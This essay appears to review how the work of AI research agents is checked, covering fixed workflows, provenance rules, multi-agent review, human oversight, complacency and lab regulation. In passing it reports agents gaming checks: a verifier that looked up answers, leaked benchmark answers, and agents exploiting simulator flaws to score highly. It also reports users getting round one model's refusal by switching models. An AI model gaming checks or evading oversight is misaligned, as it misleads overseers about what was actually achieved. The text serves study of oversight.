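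The 72 outside tasks are much better evidence. Twelve scientists each submitted six problems they had already solved, then compared the system's answers with their own. An independent coordinator collected the tasks, and Yang fixed the criteria for success before running any of them. The system solved 64 tasks with the Judge and 38 without it. On the 24 hardest tasks, it solved 19 with the Judge and 7 without. These differences are too large to be due to chance.

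It is less clear how many of the failures were silent. Two of the eight tasks that failed with the Judge ran out of memory, which stops a run visibly. They would presumably have run out of memory without the Judge too, yet Yang describes all 34 failures without it as wrong answers.

The 1.5% figure is also uncertain. It is based on two failures, but Yang's list of difficult inputs includes three that the audit missed, which would raise it to 2.2%. Only ten of those inputs tested for answers that were numerically close but physically wrong. Yang proposes three ways to detect that a solution is near a branching point. Yang also accepts that 1.5% should be treated as a lower bound until someone has tested at least one of these methods on the known failures and measured its false alarms.

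The paper names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model in one place and the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another, so the failure rate without the Judge may not apply to current models. Yang, the sole author, founded the company that develops the system and discloses this conflict of interest. Three outside researchers successfully reran the 12 design problems, but nobody has independently repeated the test on the other 122 cases.

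### Equations that do not suit the system

The Judge's mathematical tests check whether the equations have a solution and whether the computer found it, but none of them uses facts about the system the equations are supposed to describe. The equation for the basketball's fall that left out air drag would pass, because it has consistent units and a single solution that a computer can find accurately.

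In one of Yang's supplementary tests, the system modelled COVID-19 in eight US counties with a standard epidemic model. The audit confirmed that the population stayed constant, no group became negative and cumulative deaths never fell, and it flagged nothing. But the error in the predicted timing of the peak exceeded the 10% target in six of the eight counties, and was 22% in one. The model could not represent when lockdowns and other measures began, and expert models that did were more accurate.

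In another test, an astrophysicist asked about gas falling onto a compact object. The answer matched the classical formula to within 0.3%, and the astrophysicist marked it correct even though it left out the effects of relativity, which the request had not mentioned.

The Judge can detect some wrong equations, such as those with inconsistent units or impossible parameters. When Yang submitted 20 vague or incomplete requests, the planning agent wrote wrong equations for four. Yang says in one passage that the Judge caught all four, but in another that it catches 75%. An equation with consistent units but the wrong physics would be harder to catch.

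Comparing results with measurements can expose such an equation, but this requires experimental data. Yang used existing laboratory data on the ignition of methane in air and found that the system's results had an average error of 6.3%, against 3.8% for an expert's simulation.

### Giving construction and checking to fixed code

The Judge checks a specification that a language model has written. In their work on underground carbon dioxide storage, Taverniers and colleagues also leave much less of the writing to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 interprets the request and writes only the parts of the input file that no rule covers. Fixed code calculates quantities such as the starting pressures, repairs inconsistencies in the file, and checks both the input and the result.

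The team tested four versions of the system on two storage problems, with ten attempts at each problem:

| Version | Files with a valid form | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation and examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Plus fixed code that repairs the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Plus fixed code that calculates the physical setup | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

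Documentation fixed the structural errors, but none of the simulations was acceptable. All ten attempts at one problem still had the wrong starting pressure and temperature, and nine of the ten attempts at the other had well pressures that did not meet the request.

The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because Taverniers and colleagues tested the fixed code on the same two problems they had used to develop it, as they acknowledge, and "accepted" meant passing their own checks. A test with a different simulator, OpenFOAM, gives a better idea of how far the approach transfers. When the model was given written guidance but no templates, similar code raised the pass rate from 10% to 50% on one problem and from 10% to 60% on another.

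Their most useful result concerns a check that the Judge lacks, which compares the simulation with the request. One request called for injecting 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then monitoring the site until day 3,650. During development, the language model wrote files that set the rate to 5 or 10 kilograms per second and did not end the injection. If injection continued to the last day, the site would receive between 6 and 12 times the requested amount. The simulation still passed the conservation check, because the amount stored matched the amount injected, but comparing the file with the request exposed the error.

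The team also planted seven errors in a working file and turned off the checks on the input. Two of the seven simulations finished and passed every physical check on the output. In one of these, the rock layer that should seal the site was as permeable as the storage rock beneath it. Any leak during the simulated period was too small to trigger a warning, but a planner who relied on the result for a longer period could badly underestimate the risk of a leak.

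Some requirements are hard to express in code, so the team tried a language model as an additional critic. The critic found the planted contradiction in all 12 faulty inputs, but it approved only 1 of 12 sound inputs and sent the other 11 to a human. The team had decided in advance that a useful critic must approve at least 11 of the 12 sound inputs, so they left the critic out of their main system.

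### Fixed workflows and freer agents

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, tested directly how much freedom an agent should have. Their 52 tasks involved designing nanophotonic devices, which control light with structures smaller than its wavelength. They compared three arrangements:

- **Fixed workflow:** the model fills in a structured description of the device, and fixed code checks and simulates it.
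- **Free planning:** the agent chooses its own steps and can use files, but must run simulations through the same structured interface.
- **Free coding:** the agent also writes its own simulation code.

Each agent had up to five rounds and one hour per task. The table gives the average success rate over three groups of tasks:

| Model | Fixed workflow | Free planning | Free coding |
|---|---|---|---|
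| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 11.6% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.5% | 37.0% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 65.4% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 49.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.1% | 68.9% | 79.8% |

The two older Gemini models did much worse when given more freedom than when they followed the fixed workflow. The strongest models did best when they could write code, but free planning alone barely helped them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 43 of the 52 tasks with free coding and 38 with the fixed workflow. Each agent attempted each task only once, so a difference of five tasks could easily be due to chance. Free coding also used more than four times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

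Faulty code, tool errors and misplaced files caused 50 of the agents' 115 failures with free coding and none of their 100 failures with the fixed workflow. A fixed workflow also leaves a structured description of each device, which a person can inspect far more easily than a new program.

An agent bound by such rules and checks can do only what its designers provided for. Taverniers and colleagues would have to write new ones for each new kind of physics. This limit is reasonable for routine simulations, but a research agent is most useful on problems that don't yet have a routine method.

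Reducing an agent's freedom also makes its results depend more on the code that replaces its decisions. In Zhou's pipeline for high-energy astrophysics, a human-written data-processing routine left out one of the telescope's three detectors and combined uncertainties incorrectly. A person eventually reported the problem. Every analysis that used the routine would have repeated it, so agreement between those analyses would not have shown that they were correct.

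### Approved sources for every number

Zhou's pipeline analyses data from a telescope that measures X-ray polarization. When an agent submits a report, fixed code accepts a number only if it appears in the recorded output of an approved tool or in the original request, or if the agent says where it appears in a cited paper. The code does not accept web pages, failed runs, artificial data or the agent's improvised commands as sources.

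In one test, no approved tool could fit a model to the data. An agent calculated the two missing quantities with improvised code, but the final report listed them as "not measured". Leaving the values out was sensible because the fit had not subtracted background radiation, but the rule would have excluded them even if the fit had been perfect.

The system depends on its tools, and agents can write new ones. Each tool has to pass automatic tests and then a review by a language model from a different company. A person decides whether it joins the most trusted set. To test this process, Zhou planted 65 defects in the tools and submitted 69 changes with no planted defects. The automatic tests stopped 18 defects. The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 46 of the remaining 47 but rejected 40 of the 69 changes with no planted defects.

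The reviewer's approval is much more informative than its rejection. It approved 2% of the defective tools that reached it and 42% of the sound ones, so approval makes a defect much less likely. A rejection is only weak evidence of a defect, because the reviewer rejected 58% of the sound tools as well as 98% of the defective ones. Many of the disputed rejections did identify real weaknesses in a tool's tests, so they were less wasteful than one would think from their number alone.

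The detection rate may be inflated, because Zhou took 11 of the planted defects from objections the reviewer had raised in earlier work, and a reviewer is likely to do well on kinds of errors it has already caught.

Zhou acknowledges that tracing a number to its source does not show that the number is correct. The pipeline reported a strong correlation between X-ray polarization and spectral shape across 24 observations, but it did not detect that absorption had distorted the spectrum in two of them. Tracing the numbers to their sources would not reveal this distortion. The software also checks only that a number appears somewhere in the cited output, so an agent could still take it from the wrong line.

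### The source of the 215 defective tools

Zhou justifies the checks on new tools with a result from *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026): of the 222 tools that an agent wrote during one benchmark, 215 failed every hidden test. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write tools as it needed them for a series of tasks. They then ran each tool on 10 to 22 hidden inputs, about half of them designed to be difficult. Hand-written tools passed the same tests.

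The agent still passed about a third of its tasks while accumulating these tools. The benchmark scored only the answer to each task, so a defective tool caused a visible failure only if a task depended on it. An agent that keeps its tools can therefore carry a hidden defect into later work.

The figure is strong evidence that an agent's success on a task does not show that its tools work. But it comes from a pilot study of one small model, with no check on the tools it wrote, so it is weak evidence of how often current research agents write bad tools. Failing every input is also unusual, and some of the 215 tools may have done so because they returned correct values in an unexpected format, not because they calculated wrongly.

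### Google's Science One Framework

Google's system extends provenance from numbers to every claim in a paper. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, require each claim to have a recorded chain of evidence that supports it. The system takes its references from a scholarly database instead of the model's memory. It stores the raw experimental scores in a record that the agents cannot change, and links each claim to a file before writing the paper. A verifier then compares the claims with their sources and weakens any that go beyond the evidence.

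Google's researchers also built an audit with four checks:

- rerun the code and compare the score with the one in the paper;
- inspect the code for solutions that exploit the scoring method or read the answers;
- search scholarly databases for every cited paper;
- ask language models whether the described method matches the code.

The researchers applied the check to 75 papers from five systems. Science One's papers had no invented references, and every score matched when the researchers reran the code. Up to 21% of the references from competing systems did not exist, and some of those systems described sophisticated algorithms when the code contained a simple rule.

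The same team designed Science One and the audit, so the system had the advantage of being tested on what it was designed to do. If the 75 papers were evenly divided, each system wrote only 15. Even with no mismatched scores in 15 papers, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. The tasks also came from computer systems research, where a program can score each solution. Rerunning the code would not show whether a laboratory measurement was biased. Confirming that a cited paper exists also does not show that it supports the claim.

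Rerunning is still a valuable check, and it takes fairly little effort if the agent prepares for it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that must supply a single command to regenerate every number, table and figure without calling a language model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 systems and found that only 38% supplied the materials needed to repeat a run.

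### A society of 936 agents

The best evidence that agents can check one another comes from a study by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026). For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a server, wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. Most of the experiments involved small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. The agents also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. When they recalculated the main findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

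Reviewers did poorly when they had only the text. In the agents' own journal, they identified the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, but the reviewers could not distinguish a disclosed limitation from a hidden flaw.

Code made the reviews much more useful by finding errors and by showing which serious-sounding criticisms left a study's main conclusion unchanged. An agent turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120.

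While the usual reviewers were unavailable, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up instead. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study, found that the benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

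These results give good reason to expect automated review to work for computational research, provided the reviewer can run or at least read the code. The agents were much worse at interpreting results. Among 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. Some agents mistook technical faults for discoveries. One plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Recalculating the plot from the saved files would not have exposed the mistake, because it would have produced exactly the same plot.

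### Checks that share the author's errors

Many of the 936 agents used the same few families of models, and Maier reports that they shared blind spots. Shared blind spots let more errors pass a check. Suppose 10% of an agent's results are wrong and a checker misses one error in ten. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the type of error, 1% of all results will be wrong and undetected. If half of the errors instead come from a misconception that the checker shares, it will miss all of those and one in ten of the rest, so 5.5% of all results will be wrong and undetected. Adding more checkers with the same misconception cannot reduce this figure below 5%.

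*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) raises the same concern about copied agents, which can repeat one systematic error very quickly. Agreement among even many copies is therefore weak evidence.

Developers vary in how much they separate the agents that propose claims from those that check them. In the quantum physics laboratory described in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), separate agents with different contexts propose and evaluate claims. This should make an evaluator less likely to follow the proposer's reasoning, but it cannot remove a misconception that both acquired in training. *Autonomous Research Agents* recommends that the system or model that produced a claim never be the only one to accept it.

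HALO does not meet that standard. The same model designed each device and wrote the program that determined whether the design had succeeded. Optics experts reviewed the explanations of the results, but an error in the model's interpretation of a goal could have affected both the design and the test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates therefore describe whole systems, not just the quality of the designs.

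Zhou's use of a reviewer from another company is a sensible precaution, though the evidence for it is thin. In a small test, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected code from another GPT model 2.8 times per trial, about as often as code from most other companies' models. It showed no obvious favouritism, but the test did not measure how many errors it missed. The planted defects can't settle the question either, because Zhou chose them and they may not resemble the mistakes that an author and reviewer would share.

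A check written as fixed code can also contain the same errors as the work it checks. Claude Fable 5's completion check failed to detect missing experiments because it took its list of experiments from the program that had left them out. If a team misunderstands how a well should operate, it may build the same mistake into both the code that sets up the simulation and the code that checks it.

A check is most useful when it uses something the author did not supply. In the graphene study, one line of arithmetic contradicted a result that the assistant had repeatedly defended.

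## Human review and rules for agent-run research

A human reviewer can bring knowledge that many automated checks lack, such as a rough idea of the right answer or an understanding of the experiment's purpose. Whether the reviewer catches an error depends largely on when they review the work and how much of it they can see.

### When people can intervene

Oversight of an agent in a laboratory or computing centre takes four main forms:

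| Form of oversight | Example | What it can catch or prevent | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before a run | A chemist reads the protocol and releases it to the robots | A missing experimental control or an unsuitable method | Slips during the run, and changes the agent makes later |
| Limits on permissions and materials | The agent can use only listed reagents and a fixed number of processor hours | Damage beyond the limits, even if nobody notices the mistake | Wrong results obtained within the limits |
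| Alarms and stops | The robots halt when a plate jams | Faults that a sensor or program can detect | Silent failures |
| Audit afterwards | A colleague traces the reported numbers to the logs | Misreporting and some faulty methods | Errors that left no record, and harm already done |

The right form of oversight depends on whether anyone can undo the error. An audit the next morning is enough when a simulation has used the wrong time step, because the loss is one night of computing. But when a robot could use up a patient's only tissue sample on a badly designed test, only prior approval or a limit can protect the sample.

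Approval is harder in a closed loop, because someone who approves the first round has not seen the experiments that the agent will design in the tenth. Approving every round solves this but makes the laboratory wait for the reviewer. The reviewer also has to understand enough of the plan for the approval's purpose. A safety officer can confirm that a protocol uses no toxic gas without following its statistics, but that approval is no evidence that the experiment will answer its question. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, which is too strong for approvals as narrow as the safety officer's.

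Auditors detect problems more accurately with records of the work than with the finished paper alone. In a test cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), an auditor's accuracy was 53.7% from the manuscript and 81.5% with records. Peer reviewers seldom have such records. In controlled trials cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, they found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts, and training helped little.

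### A small error in drug research

Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, describes a chemistry agent checking whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect (one affecting the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts). The agent made a small mistake on this routine question and kept going. Mukherjee is concerned that when the agent bases its next decision on a wrong answer, the error can affect which tools it uses and what evidence it considers.

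A similar chemistry task in *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) shows how an error can spread. An agent must predict the main product of a reaction, check how it has written the molecule, and then calculate several of its properties. If the agent gets the product wrong and moves on, every later step will use the wrong molecule, even if a program calculates that molecule's weight correctly.

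In drug discovery, such an error can waste hours of computing. *Mozi* (2026), which presents an agent system for this field, gives the example of choosing the wrong isoform, one of several versions of the same protein. If the chosen version plays no part in the disease, searching for molecules that bind to it is scientifically worthless, even if the search finishes normally. Mozi therefore divides the work into stages, and the results of each stage must pass a set of checks before the next begins.

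Such a checkpoint helps only if it tests for the right error. A rule that candidate molecules must bind strongly would accept those that bind strongly to the wrong isoform. A biologist who reviewed the choice of isoform before the search began would be much more likely to catch the mistake.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) measured how long errors stayed hidden in 88 failed runs from a collection called Who&When. The median starting point of the error that caused the failure was 18% of the way through the run. A visible symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, or about two-thirds of the run's length, and the longest gap was 126 steps. An alarm that responds to symptoms would therefore often go off near the end of the run.

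These figures support a human check early in the run as well as before it. The reviewer would have to look for the error itself, because its effects usually wouldn't be visible yet. They should also keep looking after finding one error, since 34 of the runs studied had a second, unrelated error that contributed to the failure. The Who&When runs are general assistant tasks, so the timing may differ in laboratory work.

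### Supervising robotic laboratories

The robots at the A-Lab in Berkeley work through the night without people. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the work stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The system then sends an email and a Slack message to a graduate student, who can log in remotely, check the lab's cameras and try to fix the problem. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes further experiments, while people maintain the machines, set the research direction and decide what to test next.

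These alarms protect the machinery and samples, but they could not have prevented the dispute over how the A-Lab's software identified its products in the 2023 paper, which *Nature* later corrected.

Sisson reports that the A-Lab now works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If checking a result took a twentieth of the time a person would need to produce it, a laboratory working at that speed would need five people checking full time to cover every result. In practice, its staff have to choose which results to examine closely.

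At Ginkgo Bioworks, supervisors can also read the agent's account of its work. Co-founder Reshma Shetty told NPR that the "really wild moment" was first seeing a notebook entry written by the model (Riddle, 2026, *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*). In the GPT-5 study, one of the problems flagged in these entries led Ginkgo's staff to faulty reagents. But an entry is the agent's own interpretation, so a supervisor still needs the instrument records to check it.

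### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency to stop checking a system that is usually right. Checking less can be a reasonable way to save time, but people may not notice when they need to resume checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

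They then gave 36 Python users six programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the visible tests because of a defect in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in the other two. They warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

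A visible failure may have briefly made participants more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is consistent with attention fading once a system starts working again, but the second figure comes from just six participants. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

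The agent's first answer was wrong in four of the six tasks, so the experiment measures how well people check an agent's work more directly than it measures complacency about an agent that is usually right. People might check a more reliable agent even less.

Professional expertise does not remove the problem. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) reports on a study in which radiologists read 60 mammograms with or without AI. The AI missed a finding in only 14 of the mammograms, but on those, radiologists working without it had 32% higher sensitivity, meaning that they detected more of the true cases.

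A randomised trial with 288 researchers is more relevant to science. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) assigned the researchers to 103 teams. The teams had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper and find errors in its code or data. An error counted as major if it could affect the paper's claims.

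| Type of team | Reproduced the results | Minor errors found per team | Major errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| People assisted by ChatGPT | 91% | 1.40 | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT leading | 37% | 0.69 | 0.23 |

The first two rows matter most here. Researchers with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as those without it, a statistically significant difference. They may have relied on it too much or lost time writing prompts. In later discussions, members of the assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but their speed did not differ significantly from that of the unassisted teams.

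The bottom row is weak evidence about complacency, because those teams had to work through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, data or code themselves. The trial also took place in 2024, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and used papers written by humans. Current models would probably find many more errors, which could make the assisted teams better overall or make their members less inclined to look for errors themselves.

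According to an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, nobody has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether it changes their thinking without their noticing. A laboratory could at least test its reviewers by planting known errors in agents' work and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Rules that assume a human operator

Few rules for laboratory research mention agents, but several apply to them. These rules usually make a named person responsible for the work and are written for work that trained people carry out.

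**Good laboratory practice** is a set of quality rules for safety studies of products such as drugs and pesticides, so it does not cover an agent's search for a better battery material. Under the 1997 principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a study director approves the plan, signs the final report and takes responsibility for the validity of the data. Quality assurance staff who do not work on the study inspect it. Laboratories must also show that their computer systems suit their purpose, which is harder to do for an agent whose output varies than for an electronic balance.

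The equivalent US regulations, first issued in 1978, require automated data systems to identify the person responsible for entering the data. If an agent chooses the sample, runs the instrument and records the reading, no person enters the data. The laboratory could name whoever started the agent, but that person may never have seen the reading.

**Biosafety review.** The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets guidelines for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA at institutions that it funds for such work. Some experiments need approval from a local biosafety committee before they begin, and the lead scientist needs new approval to change them. This requirement is hard to meet in a closed loop, where an agent might switch to a different gene or host organism overnight. A committee could instead approve a range of genes and organisms, and software could restrict the agent to that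 range. US policy on research with dangerous pathogens has been under revision since an executive order of May 2025, so laboratories need to check the current requirements.

**Animal research.** In November 2026 the Israeli news site ynet reported that an agent used by the biotechnology company Exin Therapeutics had chosen a gene therapy and injected it into the brain of a live mouse with epilepsy. The first model the company tried, from Anthropic, refused because the procedure could harm the animal, so the scientists found another. A model's refusal is a weak safeguard if users can switch to a different model. US policy for federally funded animal research requires the people who perform procedures to have suitable training, but it does not explain how to apply that requirement when an agent performs the injection.

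The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. According to Journal Metrics, a website on academic publishing, the section bars AI tools from authorship and requires authors to disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper. The committee's 2024 recommendations already asked authors to describe in their methods any use of AI to collect or analyse data. Such rules make people answerable for an agent's work, but disclosure does not show that anyone checked it. The rules also apply only once the research is finished.

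Funders' policies on AI mostly concern grant applications. In 2023, NIH barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to write their critiques. In 2025, it announced that it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI and limited each lead scientist to six applications a year. The US National Science Foundation has encouraged applicants since 2023 to disclose their use of generative AI. None of these notices covers how an agent runs experiments once a grant has been awarded.

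None of these rules specifies how much of an agent's work the responsible person must examine, so a laboratory could comply with all of them and still supervise the agent poorly.

### Whether science needs autonomous agents

Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, argues that science does not need autonomous tools, even with better supervision. He responds to three arguments in their favour. Faster discoveries, he says, improve health only if they serve human values, which people disagree about and which are hard to express in algorithms. Estimates of savings often leave out the cost of developing and supervising the systems and of redoing faulty work. As for urgent problems such as climate change, he thinks the world already has enough evidence and now needs policy and conservation.

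He also objects to putting a "human in the loop" to check an agent's work, because this makes people an addition to a process that should centre on them. He would rather have people do the science and use AI to verify it.

The point about cost is persuasive, because checking is expensive even when the data and code are available. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce an economics paper. The argument about climate change is weaker, because finding a cheaper battery still takes laboratory work even when we know that emissions cause harm.

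Supporters of autonomous laboratories reply that the current way of working has drawbacks too, because delays make patients wait longer for treatments and routine work takes up time that scientists could spend on harder problems. Riddle reports that developers want robots to take over the most laborious and time-consuming tasks. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* quotes the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva, who expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents did overnight and adjusting their direction. This would leave people in charge, but Hosseini dislikes this checking role, and the studies of complacency suggest that people may do it badly.

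His alternative, in which researchers use AI to help verify human work, also has difficulties. In Brodeur's trial, researchers who worked in much this way found fewer major errors than those who worked without AI. Newer models may reverse that result, especially for computational studies, where the models can rerun the code.

Routine labour is a weaker argument for autonomy than it may seem, because a scripted robot can fill plates all night without deciding what goes into them. Letting an agent choose the experiments saves time only when the laboratory would otherwise wait for a person to decide. If an experiment takes 20 hours and a scientist needs another 24 to interpret it and design the next, an agent that does this in minutes more than doubles the pace. For an experiment that takes three months, the same agent shortens each round by about 1%.

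## The argument that validation lags behind capability

An agent that designs an experiment in minutes saves little time if the experiment takes three months. Many researchers now make a broader version of this point. They argue that agents produce results ever more cheaply while testing stays slow and expensive, so science may become less reliable. Most versions of the argument rest on some or all of four premises:

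1. Agents cut the cost of proposing and running studies faster than the cost of testing the results.
2. Testing depends on physical time, scarce equipment and expert attention.
3. Automated checks catch only the errors that someone has specified, and polished writing no longer signals good work.
4. Journals, funders and regulators change more slowly than AI models.

If agents propose more hypotheses and testing stays slow, untested results will accumulate. This backlog makes science less reliable only if people act on the untested results, which is more likely when checks are weak and institutions are slow.

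### A screen and a queue

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 candidate drugs a month, of which 5%, or 50, work. A simulation screens them, passing 80% of the drugs that work, which is 40, and wrongly passing 10% of the other 950, which is 95. The laboratory therefore receives 135 candidates a month. If it can test 135 a month and its tests are always right, it finds 40 working drugs and has no backlog.

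Now suppose the agent proposes 10,000 candidates in a month, with the same share of working drugs. The screen passes 1,350, which is ten months of laboratory work. If the agent keeps up this pace, the queue grows by nine months of work every month, and after a year it holds nine years of work.

The extra candidates may also be worse than the first ones. If a fraction p of candidates work, and the screen passes a fraction s of those and f of the rest, the share of passed candidates that work is

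ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

This share is about 30% when p is 5% and about 7% when p is 1%, although the screen is equally accurate in both cases. With p at 1%, a laboratory that tested candidates in the order they arrived would find 10 working drugs a month instead of 40.

Some evidence suggests that the quality of AI-generated ideas is a concern. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a study in which these ideas lost more of their apparent quality than human ideas did once someone carried them out.

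### Cheaper ideas, but not always cheaper tests

Google DeepMind argued for the first premise in a July 2026 essay that calls agents "conjecture machines". According to the essay, agents have made ideas and candidate solutions abundant and relatively cheap, but refuting a bad idea is still slow and costly in most fields.

The essay's main example is a question about how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade on it and had not published their answer. Google's Co-Scientist returned five possible explanations in two days and ranked the team's answer first. The essay concludes that having this idea at the start would have saved the team years. But Penadés could recognise the right answer only because his team had already done the experiments, without which he would have had five hypotheses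 to test.

A second example suggests that agents can improve the quality of candidates as well as their number. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did, but five drugs are far too few for a fair comparison.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports the best data on backlogs of untested hypotheses, from a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

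These figures weakly support the premise. Fewer than half of the scientists reported a growing backlog, and backlogs can grow for reasons other than AI, such as a cut in laboratory funding. The researchers recruited their sample through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, as Peter Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that the survey did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. Google also develops research agents and invests in automated laboratories, so it stands to gain from more spending on either.

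The cost of testing does not always stay high. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect it to change little without major investment, but they give examples of costs that have fallen and risen. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, and one estimate puts it at $2.6 billion. The premise that testing stays expensive is therefore much more convincing for medicines than for genome sequences.

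### Mathematics as the exception

In mathematics, checking a result can take almost no effort. A mathematician or an agent can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the ones before it. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, observe that this lets agents generate and check huge numbers of candidates, and that such methods have improved results on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and often settles only part of the question.

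Formal checking is so powerful here because mathematical claims, unlike simulation results, do not need to be compared with the physical world. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations to filter hypotheses but not to replace experiments. They also warn that agents are good at finding simulator flaws that let them score highly without solving the real problem.

Even in mathematics, a person has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. A formal version that did not exclude zero would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the checker would correctly accept this as a counterexample to the misstated theorem.

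People also have to understand the proofs. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a week during a challenge in February 2026. Thang Luong, who led the work, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. A backlog of unreviewed proofs is less worrying than a backlog of untested drugs, because a formally checked proof is correct even if no one has read it.

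Ease of checking also helps explain which AI abilities improve fastest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is a study by Kirgis and colleagues, whose team included all three of them, in which researchers rejected both agent-written papers. Two papers are weak evidence of a wide gap, and even weaker evidence that it is growing.

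More independent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises its latest results, in which models continued to improve quickly at coding but were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. One likely reason models do better at coding is that developers train them by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when success takes months to confirm.

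This pattern weakens the first premise a little. Agents improve most slowly at the work that is hardest to check, so the gap between capability and validation may grow less than one would expect from progress in mathematics. But an agent can produce many plausible hypotheses without good judgement.

### Time, equipment and attention

Automated laboratories can run more experiments, but they do much less to shorten each one. Suppose a test requires growing cells for three weeks. A laboratory with ten times as many incubators can test ten times as many candidates at once, which would clear the queue in the drug example. But if each experiment depends on the result of the last, ten rounds will still take 30 weeks.

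James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can so far use robots mostly for some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) adds that in most self-driving laboratories a person still decides whether a proposed experiment is feasible and informative. Faster robots would leave that person with more proposed experiments to judge.

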